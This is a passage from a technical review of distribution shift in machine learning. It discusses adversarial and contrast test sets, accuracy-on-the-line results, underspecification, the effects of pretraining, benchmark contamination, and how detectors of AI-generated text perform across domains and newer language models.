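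People can write more natural examples. For Adversarial NLI, writers saw a premise and a label and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but fooled a model. Other people then checked the label. The researchers ran three rounds, each against a stronger model. Dynabench is an online platform that extends this approach to other tasks and lets researchers replace the model as better ones appear.

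Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that tests designed to fool a model guarantee low scores for current models while obscuring the abilities a benchmark should measure. Suppose one model is right on 90% of ordinary examples and another on 85%, with independent errors. On a test set made up of the first model's mistakes, the first model scores 0% and the second 85%. The test set is not a random sample of what users write, so neither score measures how well the model would work for them.

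Defenders can reply that the mistakes are real, and that repeated rounds against new models keep the test from targeting only one. This reply is stronger if different models make the same mistakes, and Jia and Liang provide some evidence on this. The model BiDAF scored 45.7 with randomly chosen distracting sentences, 40.3 with sentences selected to fool a different model, and 34.3 with sentences selected to fool BiDAF itself. Nearly half of the effect of selection therefore carried over between models, revealing a weakness they shared. Jia and Liang also tried strings of ten words with no regard for grammar. BiDAF scored 4.8 with the strings selected against it, but a combination of several BiDAF models scored 46.4 with the same strings, so their effect was mostly specific to one model.

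Training on such examples has a similar limitation. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets but worse on a varied collection of other test sets. Because the assignment was random, differences between the workers are unlikely to explain this result. Gardner and colleagues had a related worry, that even seeing a model's answers would bias the edits toward its quirks, so they kept models out of the writing of contrast sets.

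### Inoculation

A low score on an edited test shows that a high score on the original test was not enough to prove that the model had learned the task. People often also take it as evidence that the model has not learned the task, but the training data may have contained too few examples of the kind in the test, as with BERT on HANS.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, try to separate gaps in the data from limits of the model. They take a model that has already been trained, train it further on a small number of examples from the challenge set, and test it again on both the original and challenge sets. They interpret the results as follows:

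| Result of the extra training | Interpretation | Tests with this result |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge score rises, original score holds | The original training data lacked variety | "And true is true" or "and false is not true" after the hypothesis |
| Neither score changes much | The model has a more basic weakness | Spelling errors, very long premises |
| Original score falls | The two datasets conflict in some way | Numerical reasoning, distracting sentences in SQuAD |

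For the two added phrases, 100 examples were enough to close more than 90% of ESIM's gap. This is good evidence that ESIM could handle the phrases, but they are the same in every example, so it could have learned to ignore them. Jia and Liang's retrained model did something similar, and only a test that moved the sentence revealed this.

The recovery on the numerical test is more clearly misleading. ESIM closed the whole gap after training on only 100 examples, too few to learn arithmetic from. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score over 80% on the test. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled neutral. The stress test had its own artifact, and learning it lowered accuracy on MultiNLI.

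A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret. The model may be unable to learn the skill, or it may just need more examples. On spelling errors, a version of ESIM that also read individual letters improved no more than the ordinary one, so the problem was not only that ESIM treated misspelled words as unknown. On long premises, ESIM had lost only 2.5 points to begin with, too small a drop to suggest a fundamental weakness.

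Newer models can also improve on a challenge set while getting worse on the original test. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?*, a 2021 study of inference from tables, trained RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples. The model's accuracy rose on the altered test set but fell on the original test sets.

### Contrast sets written by language models

Writing edits by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Howard, Singer and colleagues (*NeuroCounterfactuals*, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews, allowing larger changes than the minimal edits Kaushik and colleagues had asked for. In some settings, the rewritten reviews were better training data for sentiment classifiers than hand-edited ones.

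Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite hypotheses from SNLI's test set so that the correct label changed. Gemini produced 3,000 examples in 90 minutes. ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained model, scored 89.0% on the original test set and 83.2% on the new examples.

That drop may be due more to wrong labels than to the model. Lin checked only 10% of the examples by hand and judged their quality high, but did not report an error rate. A model that was right on 89% of the correctly labelled examples would score 83.2% if 6.5% of all the labels were wrong and it never agreed with a wrong one. Comparing the model's score with human scores, as Gardner and colleagues did, would help to rule this out.

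Lin then added the 3,000 examples to the training data. Accuracy on them rose to 90.6%, but this mostly shows that the model could fit examples it had trained on. The score of 89.1% on the original test set is also less reliable, because the added examples reused premises from that set. A second machine-written contrast set provides better evidence, with accuracy rising from 85.0% to 87.9%. The retrained model corrected 4.7% of the answers in this set but got 1.7% wrong that had previously been right. More than half of these new errors were on neutral pairs. For example, the model now labeled the claim that boys were developing their spatial reasoning as entailed by a description of them playing with Legos.

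## Does a higher score on the original test predict a higher score on shifted data?

The model with the best MultiNLI score scored worst on four of Naik and colleagues' six stress tests, but image models ranked in almost the same order on Recht and colleagues' new photographs as on the original test. Developers who choose the classifier with the highest original score need to know which result is more typical.

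### What the theory allows

The standard guarantees limit how far a classifier's accuracy can move. For a classifier f, an original distribution D and a shifted distribution D′, they have the form

$$|\text{acc}_D(f)-\text{acc}_{D'}(f)|\;\le\;d(D,D')$$

where d is a distance between the distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. "The classifier is right" is an event, so its probability can't change by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.02, a classifier with 95% accuracy will have between 93% and 97% on the shifted data. If the distance is 0.6, it could have anything from 35% to 100%.

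Large total variation distances between datasets are common. The distance is at least 1 − 2ε, where ε is the balanced error of a domain classifier, which predicts which dataset an example came from. For the X-rays of healthy children that Vangala and colleagues studied, ε was about 19%, so the bound on accuracy loss would allow a drop of about 60 points.

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a refined bound that measures the distance between the two distributions using only the differences that the chosen kind of classifier can detect. But the bound also includes the combined error of the best single classifier on both distributions, which nobody can measure without labels from the shifted one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out that bounds of this type are precise only when accuracy on the original and shifted data is nearly equal. Under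 these bounds, a classifier with a higher original score could still do much worse than another classifier after the shift.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues then trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to vision transformers. They tested each model on held-out data from the dataset it was trained on and on shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. Under most of the shifts, the points lay close to a straight line, though accuracy was much lower on the shifted data than on the held-out data.

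The line is much clearer on the probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The probit of an accuracy is the number z such that a standard normal variable falls below z with that probability, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. With Φ⁻¹ for the probit, a slope a and an intercept b, the line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D})+b$$

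A slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5 give the following predictions:

| Original accuracy | Probit | Probit after the shift | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.83 | 97% |

Three of Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models lost 2.9, 8.1 and 12.5 percentage points of accuracy on the new images, but on the probit scale each fell by nearly the same amount, 0.44 or 0.45. With a drop of that size, a model that improves from 90% to 95% on the original test gains about nine points on the shifted one.

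Miller and colleagues report how well a straight line fits each pair of datasets. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy, on the probit scale, that the line accounts for:

| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A repeated collection (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same categories (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
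| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photos, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photos, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing the training settings, training time or amount of training data mostly moved a model along the line. Networks trained on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 stayed on it.

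A high R² is less useful for choosing between two similar models. Suppose a group of models has original accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, and a line with slope 1 fits their shifted accuracies against these with an R² of 0.98. The standard deviation around the line is then about 0.07. A model with 95% accuracy is only 0.09 ahead of one with 94% on this scale, so pairs like this would swap ranks on the shifted data almost one time in five. The R² is high partly because the models range from very poor to excellent.

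### Effective robustness

If shifted accuracy usually rises with original accuracy, a method that improves the shifted score may just be producing a better model in the ordinary sense. To separate the two, Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020) proposed effective robustness, which is a model's shifted accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{D'}(f)-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D(f))+b\big)$$

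A model that scores 95% on the original test and 87% on the shifted one lies on the line from the example above, so its effective robustness is about zero. A second model scores 90% and 84%. The line predicts 78% for it, so its effective robustness is about six points. The first model is still the better choice for a developer who expects shifted data, because it classifies more of that data correctly. Researchers use effective robustness to test whether a training method does anything beyond raising ordinary accuracy, and the result depends on which models they used to fit the line.

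### Why models line up

Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra suggested that models' scores on the original and shifted tests fall along a line when the shift is mild and a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. If the stronger model were right everywhere the weaker one was, no change in the mix of examples could give the weaker one a higher score.

Miller and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on a simple model of the data. Two equally common classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ. The shift multiplies the centres by α, moves them apart or together by a distance β along a random direction, and multiplies the standard deviation by γ. For any linear classifier that doesn't depend on that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

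$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D})\right|\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 95% falls to about 87.5% for any linear classifier the developer trained. If β = 0.5, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the probit of the new accuracy can differ from its predicted value by up to 0.14 in 100 dimensions, but by only 0.004 in 100,000. In 100,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so moving the centres along it hardly changes the classifier's accuracy.

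Spurious features are a problem for this explanation. Training makes classifiers sensitive to a spurious feature, so a shift that reverses that feature's correlation with the label is not in a random direction relative to the classifiers. Miller and colleagues similarly note that if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction of the shift to lower their accuracy, the relation between original and shifted accuracy can be far from linear.

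How closely accuracy on shifted data follows a line against accuracy on the original test also depends on how the shift changes the spread of the data. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images themselves, R² rose to 0.93, as they had expected from their theory.

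### Same score, different behaviour

The clearest exception was the tumour slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95% on slides from the new one. Neither averaging each kind of model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced it considerably. Part of the spread may come from the test set, where many image patches share a slide or hospital and so are not independent. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found that repeating similar images in the test set made shifted scores more variable.

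Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the original distribution but behave differently on other data. The network that told stars from moons by their location is a simple case. If two rules score equally well on the original test, which one a network learns may depend on the random numbers that set its initial weights and the order of its training examples. D'Amour and colleagues found the problem in image recognition, medical imaging, language, predictions from patient records and genomics.

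*BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020) describes fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random initial weights of the final classifier and the random order of the training examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI was always between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS sentences in which subject and object change places ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The 0% that BERT scored on such sentences in the original HANS study was therefore one possible outcome of this training procedure. A developer looking only at MultiNLI scores could not have told how well a particular model would do on them.

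### When better models do worse

Under underspecification, the original score can't identify the better model. A higher original score can also go with a lower shifted score. In the earlier two-feature example, the core feature was right 85% of the time, and the spurious one was right 95% of the time before the shift and 10% after it. If a model follows the spurious feature on a random share s of inputs and the core feature on the rest, its original accuracy is (85 + 10s)% and its shifted accuracy is (85 − 75s)%. At s = 0.5, these are 90% and 47.5%. Raising s lowers shifted accuracy by 7.5 points for every point it adds to original accuracy.

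Researchers disagreed about whether more accurate models are ever less robust on real data. Florian Wenzel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned many pretrained networks on a large collection of datasets and found no such case. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, replied that such studies had compared the wrong models.

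The researchers took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on the tumour slides, differing only in their random seeds. They retrained each network's last layer with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within nearly every network, versions with higher original accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital, although the differences in original accuracy were small. To get a wider range of original accuracy, the researchers also trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features. Among these 24,000 models, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with original accuracy and then fell, and the decline was now easy to see.

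When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, differences between the networks hid the trade-off within each one. The points formed a vertical line, with similar scores on the original test but very different scores on the shifted data, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported for this dataset.

Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five other datasets, this time with standard training methods and no diversity penalty. On Waterbirds and on a dataset of research papers from different years, stopping training when the original score was highest gave a different model from stopping when the shifted score was highest. Researchers who keep only the models with the highest original score will miss this pattern, and Teney and colleagues criticise several studies for selecting models this way.

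Teney and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy on the original slides and accuracy on the new hospital's slides among models that one training procedure could produce. Other researchers, who built extra knowledge of the task into their training methods, got higher scores on both sets of slides than any of those models, so improving accuracy at the new hospital doesn't always mean losing accuracy on the original slides. Teney and colleagues also say that it is hard to estimate how often such trade-offs occur.

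### Do benchmarks contain the shifts that matter?

If classifiers rely on spurious features, it is puzzling that better original scores so often bring better shifted scores. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many benchmarks simply don't include shifts that make those features harmful. (Teney and colleagues also speak of misspecification, but they mean a conflict between the goal of ordinary training and accuracy on shifted data. Here it is the benchmark that is misspecified.)

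The two-feature example shows that a benchmark can have a real shift that lowers accuracy and still give a higher score to a classifier that relies on the spurious feature. If the spurious feature is right 90% of the time on the new data instead of 95%, the rule that follows it drops to 90% accuracy, but the rule that follows the core feature stays at 85%. The core-feature rule scores higher only if the spurious feature is right less than 85% of the time.

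Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen describes one such condition: the correlation between the label and the features that don't cause it must reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise. The 2025 team found that most of the leading benchmarks they checked still showed accuracy on the line. They suggest looking for datasets in which an event such as a pandemic has changed the usual correlations.

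This is a strong objection to concluding from the line that models have no harmful spurious features, because the benchmark may never have tested for such features. It is a weaker objection to using the original score as a guide. On the benchmarks that the team calls misspecified, models with better original scores do make fewer errors on the shifted data, and the same may be true for a developer whose own shift is similar. Keeping only benchmarks without the line would also select for cases in which original scores mislead, so researchers couldn't use the remaining benchmarks to estimate how common those cases are.

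### Subsets hidden by the average

A shift can also make a spurious feature harmful for only some of the new examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such examples with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then searched for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy had the lowest correlation with accuracy on the original test. Checking every subset is infeasible, so they gave each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty for departing from the chosen size.

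The table shows the largest subsets for which the researchers report a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Pearson correlation measures how closely the probit accuracies follow a straight line. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Shifted data | Examples | Largest subset | Pearson, all examples | Pearson, subset | Rank, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
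| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments, new demographic mix | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects, new photo collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
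| Animals, new camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects, sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The researchers say their conclusions are the same with rank correlation. This is true of most rows, but for hospital 5 and the sketches the rank correlation is positive while the Pearson correlation is negative, which a few unusual models may explain.

A program that searches for a negative correlation may find one by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the subset and 20% to tune the search, and calculated the correlations on the remaining 20%. With the chest X-rays, they also tested the subset on model designs that weren't used to choose it, and the negative correlation was weaker but still present. Reasonably large random subsets had roughly the same correlation as the full data. These checks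 are good evidence that the pattern holds for new models, but they don't test whether it holds for new patients, because the same X-rays were used to choose the subset and to measure the correlation.

Hard examples don't explain the result either. When the researchers selected the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation in small subsets was usually close to zero, because almost every model fails on those examples. In subsets of 5,000 X-rays, the correlation was −0.40 for the hardest examples, −0.98 for those chosen by OODSelect and 0.86 for those chosen at random.

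Wrong labels are a more serious alternative explanation, because a better model will disagree with a wrong label more often. But if there are two possible labels and the models' errors are unrelated to the labelling mistakes, wrong labels would reverse the trend only if they made up more than half the labels in the subset. For the chest X-rays, that would mean over 38% of the whole collection was mislabelled. Among vision-language models, which match pictures to descriptions, and which had no training on the task's own examples, those that did better on the original data also tended to do better on the selected subsets, with correlations of at least 0.62. Mislabelled images should have lowered the better models' scores here too. The inverse pattern therefore seems more likely to come from something the other models learned from the original training data, although the vision-language models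 may have seen these public datasets before.

The correlations don't measure how large the differences in accuracy are. Suppose one model scores 70% on all the shifted X-rays and a better one scores 75%. The better model could still be two points behind on 77% of the images, at 76% against 78%, if it led by about 28 points on the rest. If many models followed this pattern exactly, the correlation on that 77% would be −1, but few people would reject the better model because of it.

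It is also unclear what the selected examples have in common. Among the chest X-rays, a category of less common conditions of the lining around the lungs made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full data. The two also differed in sex, race and medical devices. Most of the other datasets don't record such details, and descriptions written by language models were inconsistent. The abstract in the conference proceedings says only that the overall correlation "can be an artifact" of combining different examples, while another version has "is often" instead of "can be". The evidence supports the weaker wording because it doesn't establish that spurious features caused the pattern in each dataset.

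### Choosing between models

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from very weak to very strong, and for most of their shifts, a large gain on the original test came with a gain on the shifted data. Teney and colleagues compared versions of the same network, whose original accuracies differed little, and the version with the higher original accuracy sometimes did worse on the shifted data. The subsets that OODSelect finds are relevant to a third comparison, between a model that is better on average and one that is better for some of the people it will be used on.

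None of these researchers drew a random sample of the shifts that classifiers meet in use, so their results can't show how likely the classifier with the higher original score is to do worse on shifted data. For a particular shift, a small labelled sample can reveal a large drop in accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 independent examples from a new hospital give a margin of about 14 points, which is enough to distinguish a tumour classifier that is right 95% of the time from one that is guessing, even if both scored 95% on the original slides.

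## Have large pretrained models removed the problem?

Developers now rarely train a classifier from scratch. They start with a model pretrained on a large, general collection of text or images, then either train it further on examples of the task (fine-tuning) or describe the task in a prompt. If that collection included sketches, night-time photographs and many styles of writing, the model should already have learned from many of the kinds of input that a small training set would lack.

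Some of the results above support the idea that large pretrained models have removed the problem. BERT lost far less accuracy on the revised film reviews than a classifier that weighs individual words, and some newer image models lost almost no accuracy on ImageNetV2 when any valid label counted as correct.

### Old language tests, newer models

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, checked how many of the usual language tests were still difficult for models. They collected 101 pairings of a training set with a shifted test set or challenge set from 177 conference papers from 2020 to 2022. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and averaged each result over three training runs.

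On 14 of the pairings, at least one model scored over 90% on the ordinary test and no more than 3 points lower on the shifted one. A small model was enough in most of these cases. On some other pairings, the models also lost little but had scored below 90% on the ordinary test, so the 14 do not include every shift that had become harmless. Almost all the shifts for checking claims against evidence and for recognising paraphrases still did harm. No reading comprehension model had both an F1 score above 90 and a similar score on text from a new source.

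Challenge sets were harder. For each set, the table gives the best score by any model that reached at least 85% on its ordinary test, and that model's ordinary score:

| Challenge set | Best score | Same model, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| Revised film reviews | 94.5 | 96.6 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | 92.1 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 92.3 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 66.0 | 92.1 |
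| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 92.1 |
| PAWS-QQP (paraphrases) | 50.9 | 93.1 |
| SQuAD with distracting sentences | 84.1 | 93.8 |
| Quoref | 64.1 | 91.8 |

(The last two rows are F1 scores. The others are accuracies in percent.)

PAWS-QQP contains pairs of questions that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, and 50.9% is a very poor score for a yes-or-no task. The low scores on Adversarial NLI are weaker evidence, since people wrote its examples to defeat earlier models. At least one of the HANS figures must be wrong, because Gupta and colleagues also list 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which is impossible if no model did better than about 71% on two of its three parts.

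Increasing model size reduced some weaknesses but not others. All 19 models scored above 89% on recognising duplicate questions, but on CheckList's simple tests of the same task, one scored only 51%. On seven of those tests, no model scored above 60%. The larger versions generally did better, though the gains levelled off. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters did no better than an older one with 11 billion.

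Changing the training data helped more on HANS. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter model on WANLI, the partly machine-written dataset described earlier, and it no longer did worse on any part of HANS than on its ordinary test. However, it scored only 78.3% on the ordinary test, which left less room for a drop. The result suggests that much of the weakness had come from the fine-tuning examples.

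These results are for models from 2023 and earlier. The strongest language models of 2026 are far more capable and may score much higher on the same test sets.

### New kinds of input and biased data

Why would pretraining cure one weakness and leave another? Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, propose a rule of thumb: pretraining helps with inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data, but not with biases inside that data. They start from logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained by gradient descent. Suppose the training inputs vary only in some directions, which together form a subspace W. If the training loss has a minimum, the final weights are

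$$\hat w = w^{*}+\mathrm{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\,w_{\text{init}}$$

The term w* depends only on the training data. The other term is the part of the initial weights at right angles to W. Training leaves this part unchanged because every gradient step adds some combination of training inputs to the weights, so the weights never move in a direction in which the inputs do not vary.

Suppose a classifier tells cats (positive score) from dogs (negative score) using the animal's shape, whether the photograph was taken indoors, and how dark the scene is. All the training photographs were taken in daytime, so darkness is always 0 and training never changes its weight. Training gives shape a weight of 2. A cat photographed at night has a shape value of +1, a darkness value of 1 and, in this example, an indoor value of 0. If the darkness weight started at −3, the score is −1 and the classifier is wrong.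 If pretraining had already brought that weight to 0, the score is 2 and the classifier is right. But if 90% of the training cats were indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, training gives the indoor feature the same weight from any starting point, so pretraining makes no difference.

The theorem covers only linear models. Two deep networks with different starting points can disagree even on familiar inputs, so whether the rule applies to them has to be tested by experiment. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made four shifted versions of ImageNet. Two contained only familiar kinds of input. In one of these, a colour tint matched the label during training but not afterwards, and in the other, the relative frequencies of the categories changed. The remaining two versions contained new kinds of input, either an unfamiliar tint or upside-down pictures. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness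 (accuracy above the line for models trained from scratch) on the familiar inputs and a substantial amount on the new ones.

They found a similar split with existing test sets. Some of 55 pretrained models had substantial effective robustness, relative to 78 models trained from scratch, on sketches of ImageNet's categories. On ImageNetV2, the highest effective robustness was only 1.8 points, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion captioned images. ImageNetV2 closely resembles ImageNet, and if its images are simply harder to classify, pretraining has little unfamiliarity to overcome.

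The clearest case of bias is hair colour in CelebA, where 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained to match pictures with descriptions, on the whole dataset. Its accuracy in the worst group was little better than the line predicted. They then fine-tuned CLIP on just 64 images, 32 photographs of women and 32 copies with the hair colour edited, so that only hair colour predicted the label. This time both its overall accuracy and its effective robustness were high. The 64 images included no men, so the model had to extend what it learned from women to men. Pretrained models did this better than models trained from scratch.

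The rule is less clear-cut for language models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that Tu and colleagues (2020) argued that pretraining does help with spurious correlations in text, because a pretrained model generalises better from the few training examples that contradict them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider this compatible with their account, since generalising from a few counterexamples is a kind of extrapolation. But this makes it harder to separate bias from poor extrapolation, because the failures on HANS could be described either as a bias in MultiNLI or as the result of too few examples in one region of its data.

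### When the training data are unknown

The rule assumes that someone can say what the training data contained. For a model that a developer only prompts, the training data are mostly the pretraining corpus, which may be a large part of the web and may not be published by its owner. Calling a test "out-of-distribution" for such a model is therefore often a guess. *LAION-C* made this point about images. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) make the same point about text in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, and note that earlier evaluations of language models often assumed a shift without measuring it.

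Contamination is a more specific problem, in which the corpus contains the test questions themselves. It can make a model look either more or less sensitive to shift than it is. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40% of a public test and gets 70% of the other questions right, for a total score of 82%. On a fresh set of equally hard questions it scores 70%. The 12-point drop looks like damage from a shift, although the model is equally good at the unseen questions in both sets. If the corpus had contained both sets, the scores might have matched and hidden a real weakness.

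The MATH benchmark of competition problems is a suspected case. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, expected that GPT-4.1 had seen MATH in training but not MATH-Perturb, a later set of altered versions of its problems. Huang and colleagues (2025) built MATH-Perturb because they were worried about memorisation, and found that language models did significantly worse on it. Some alterations change details such as the numbers but not the method of solution, while others change the logic of the problem. A drop on the first kind is better evidence of memorisation, because a drop on the second could also mean that the new problems are harder, as with Recht and colleagues' photographs.

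Researchers can also pick models whose training data are at least partly documented. Gupta and colleagues tested Mistral-7B because, according to its release notes, its instruction data did not include the standard language datasets, though its pretraining corpus may still have included them. They used Flan-T5 for their contrast-set experiments, and its instruction data included training examples for every task but one. Even so, it got every example in a contrast set right much less often than it got the original question right.

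### Detectors of machine-written text

A developer who fine-tunes a classifier on a dataset of their own knows at least that part of its training data. Detectors of AI-generated text are an example in wide use. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on four public benchmarks. It matched or beat most of the specialised detectors that other researchers had designed for them. Then they tested each detector on the other benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts each one caught with its cut-off set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts:

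| Trained on | Peer reviews (IntelLabs) | Ten kinds of text (MAGE) | Academic writing (FAID) | Five kinds of text (MIRAGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |

Every detector did best or nearly best on its own benchmark, except the one trained on MIRAGE, which did better on peer reviews. The choice of measure also matters a lot. On FAID, that detector had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.920 but caught only 4.2% of the machine-written texts at the 1% cut-off. Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on adjusting the cut-off to suit human writing in the new benchmark.

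Both the topics and the language models that wrote the texts may differ between benchmarks. To change only the topic, Shen and colleagues trained on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. The detection rate at the 1% cut-off ranged from 27.4% to 86.6% across domains and averaged 58.8%, compared with 80.1% on MAGE's ordinary test.

The detectors also gave extreme probabilities. In 99.4% of 10,000 predictions on held-out domains, they put the probability that a machine had written the text at 5% or less, or at 95% or more. Only 69% of these confident predictions were correct. Nearly all the mistakes were human texts classified as machine-written. Of 5,000 texts by people, 3,019 (60.4%) were given a probability of at least 95%. If a teacher used such a detector on 90 essays written by students and 10 written by machines, it would wrongly flag about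 54 students' essays, and over 80% of the essays it flagged would be false positives. AUROC still averaged 0.934 despite these errors, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and a human text at 96% can still rank below a machine-written one at 99%.

Pooling several benchmarks for training helped but left a large gap. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found, in preliminary work for *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, that detectors did poorly on domains that were scarce in training, so they collected human texts from eight domains. A few labelled examples from the new domain can help more directly. Shen and colleagues adapted a second detector with ten examples of each kind and combined it with the original, which raised the average detection rate from 58.8% to 69.0%.

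Some transfers work. On HC3, an early collection of ChatGPT answers, the MAGE detector caught 89.6% of machine-written texts at the 1% cut-off, more than it caught on MAGE itself. The HC3 answers may just be easy to recognise.

New language models create a distribution shift that developers of detectors for AI-written text cannot completely prepare for. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained small detectors on abstracts of scientific papers that one language model had rewritten, then tested them on abstracts rewritten by other models. A detector trained on the output of Llama 3.3 caught 55% of the sentences written by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Detectors tested on text from the same model they were trained on almost always caught more than 89%.

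The same thing happened to Pangram, a commercial detector. After GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. A new version of Pangram in May did much better. At about the time of the 34% result, the company had reported detecting 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues don't know why the figures differ, but suggest that the length of their texts, or their prompt and data, may have been unusual for Pangram. The failure on scientific abstracts may therefore not extend to everything GPT-5.4 writes.

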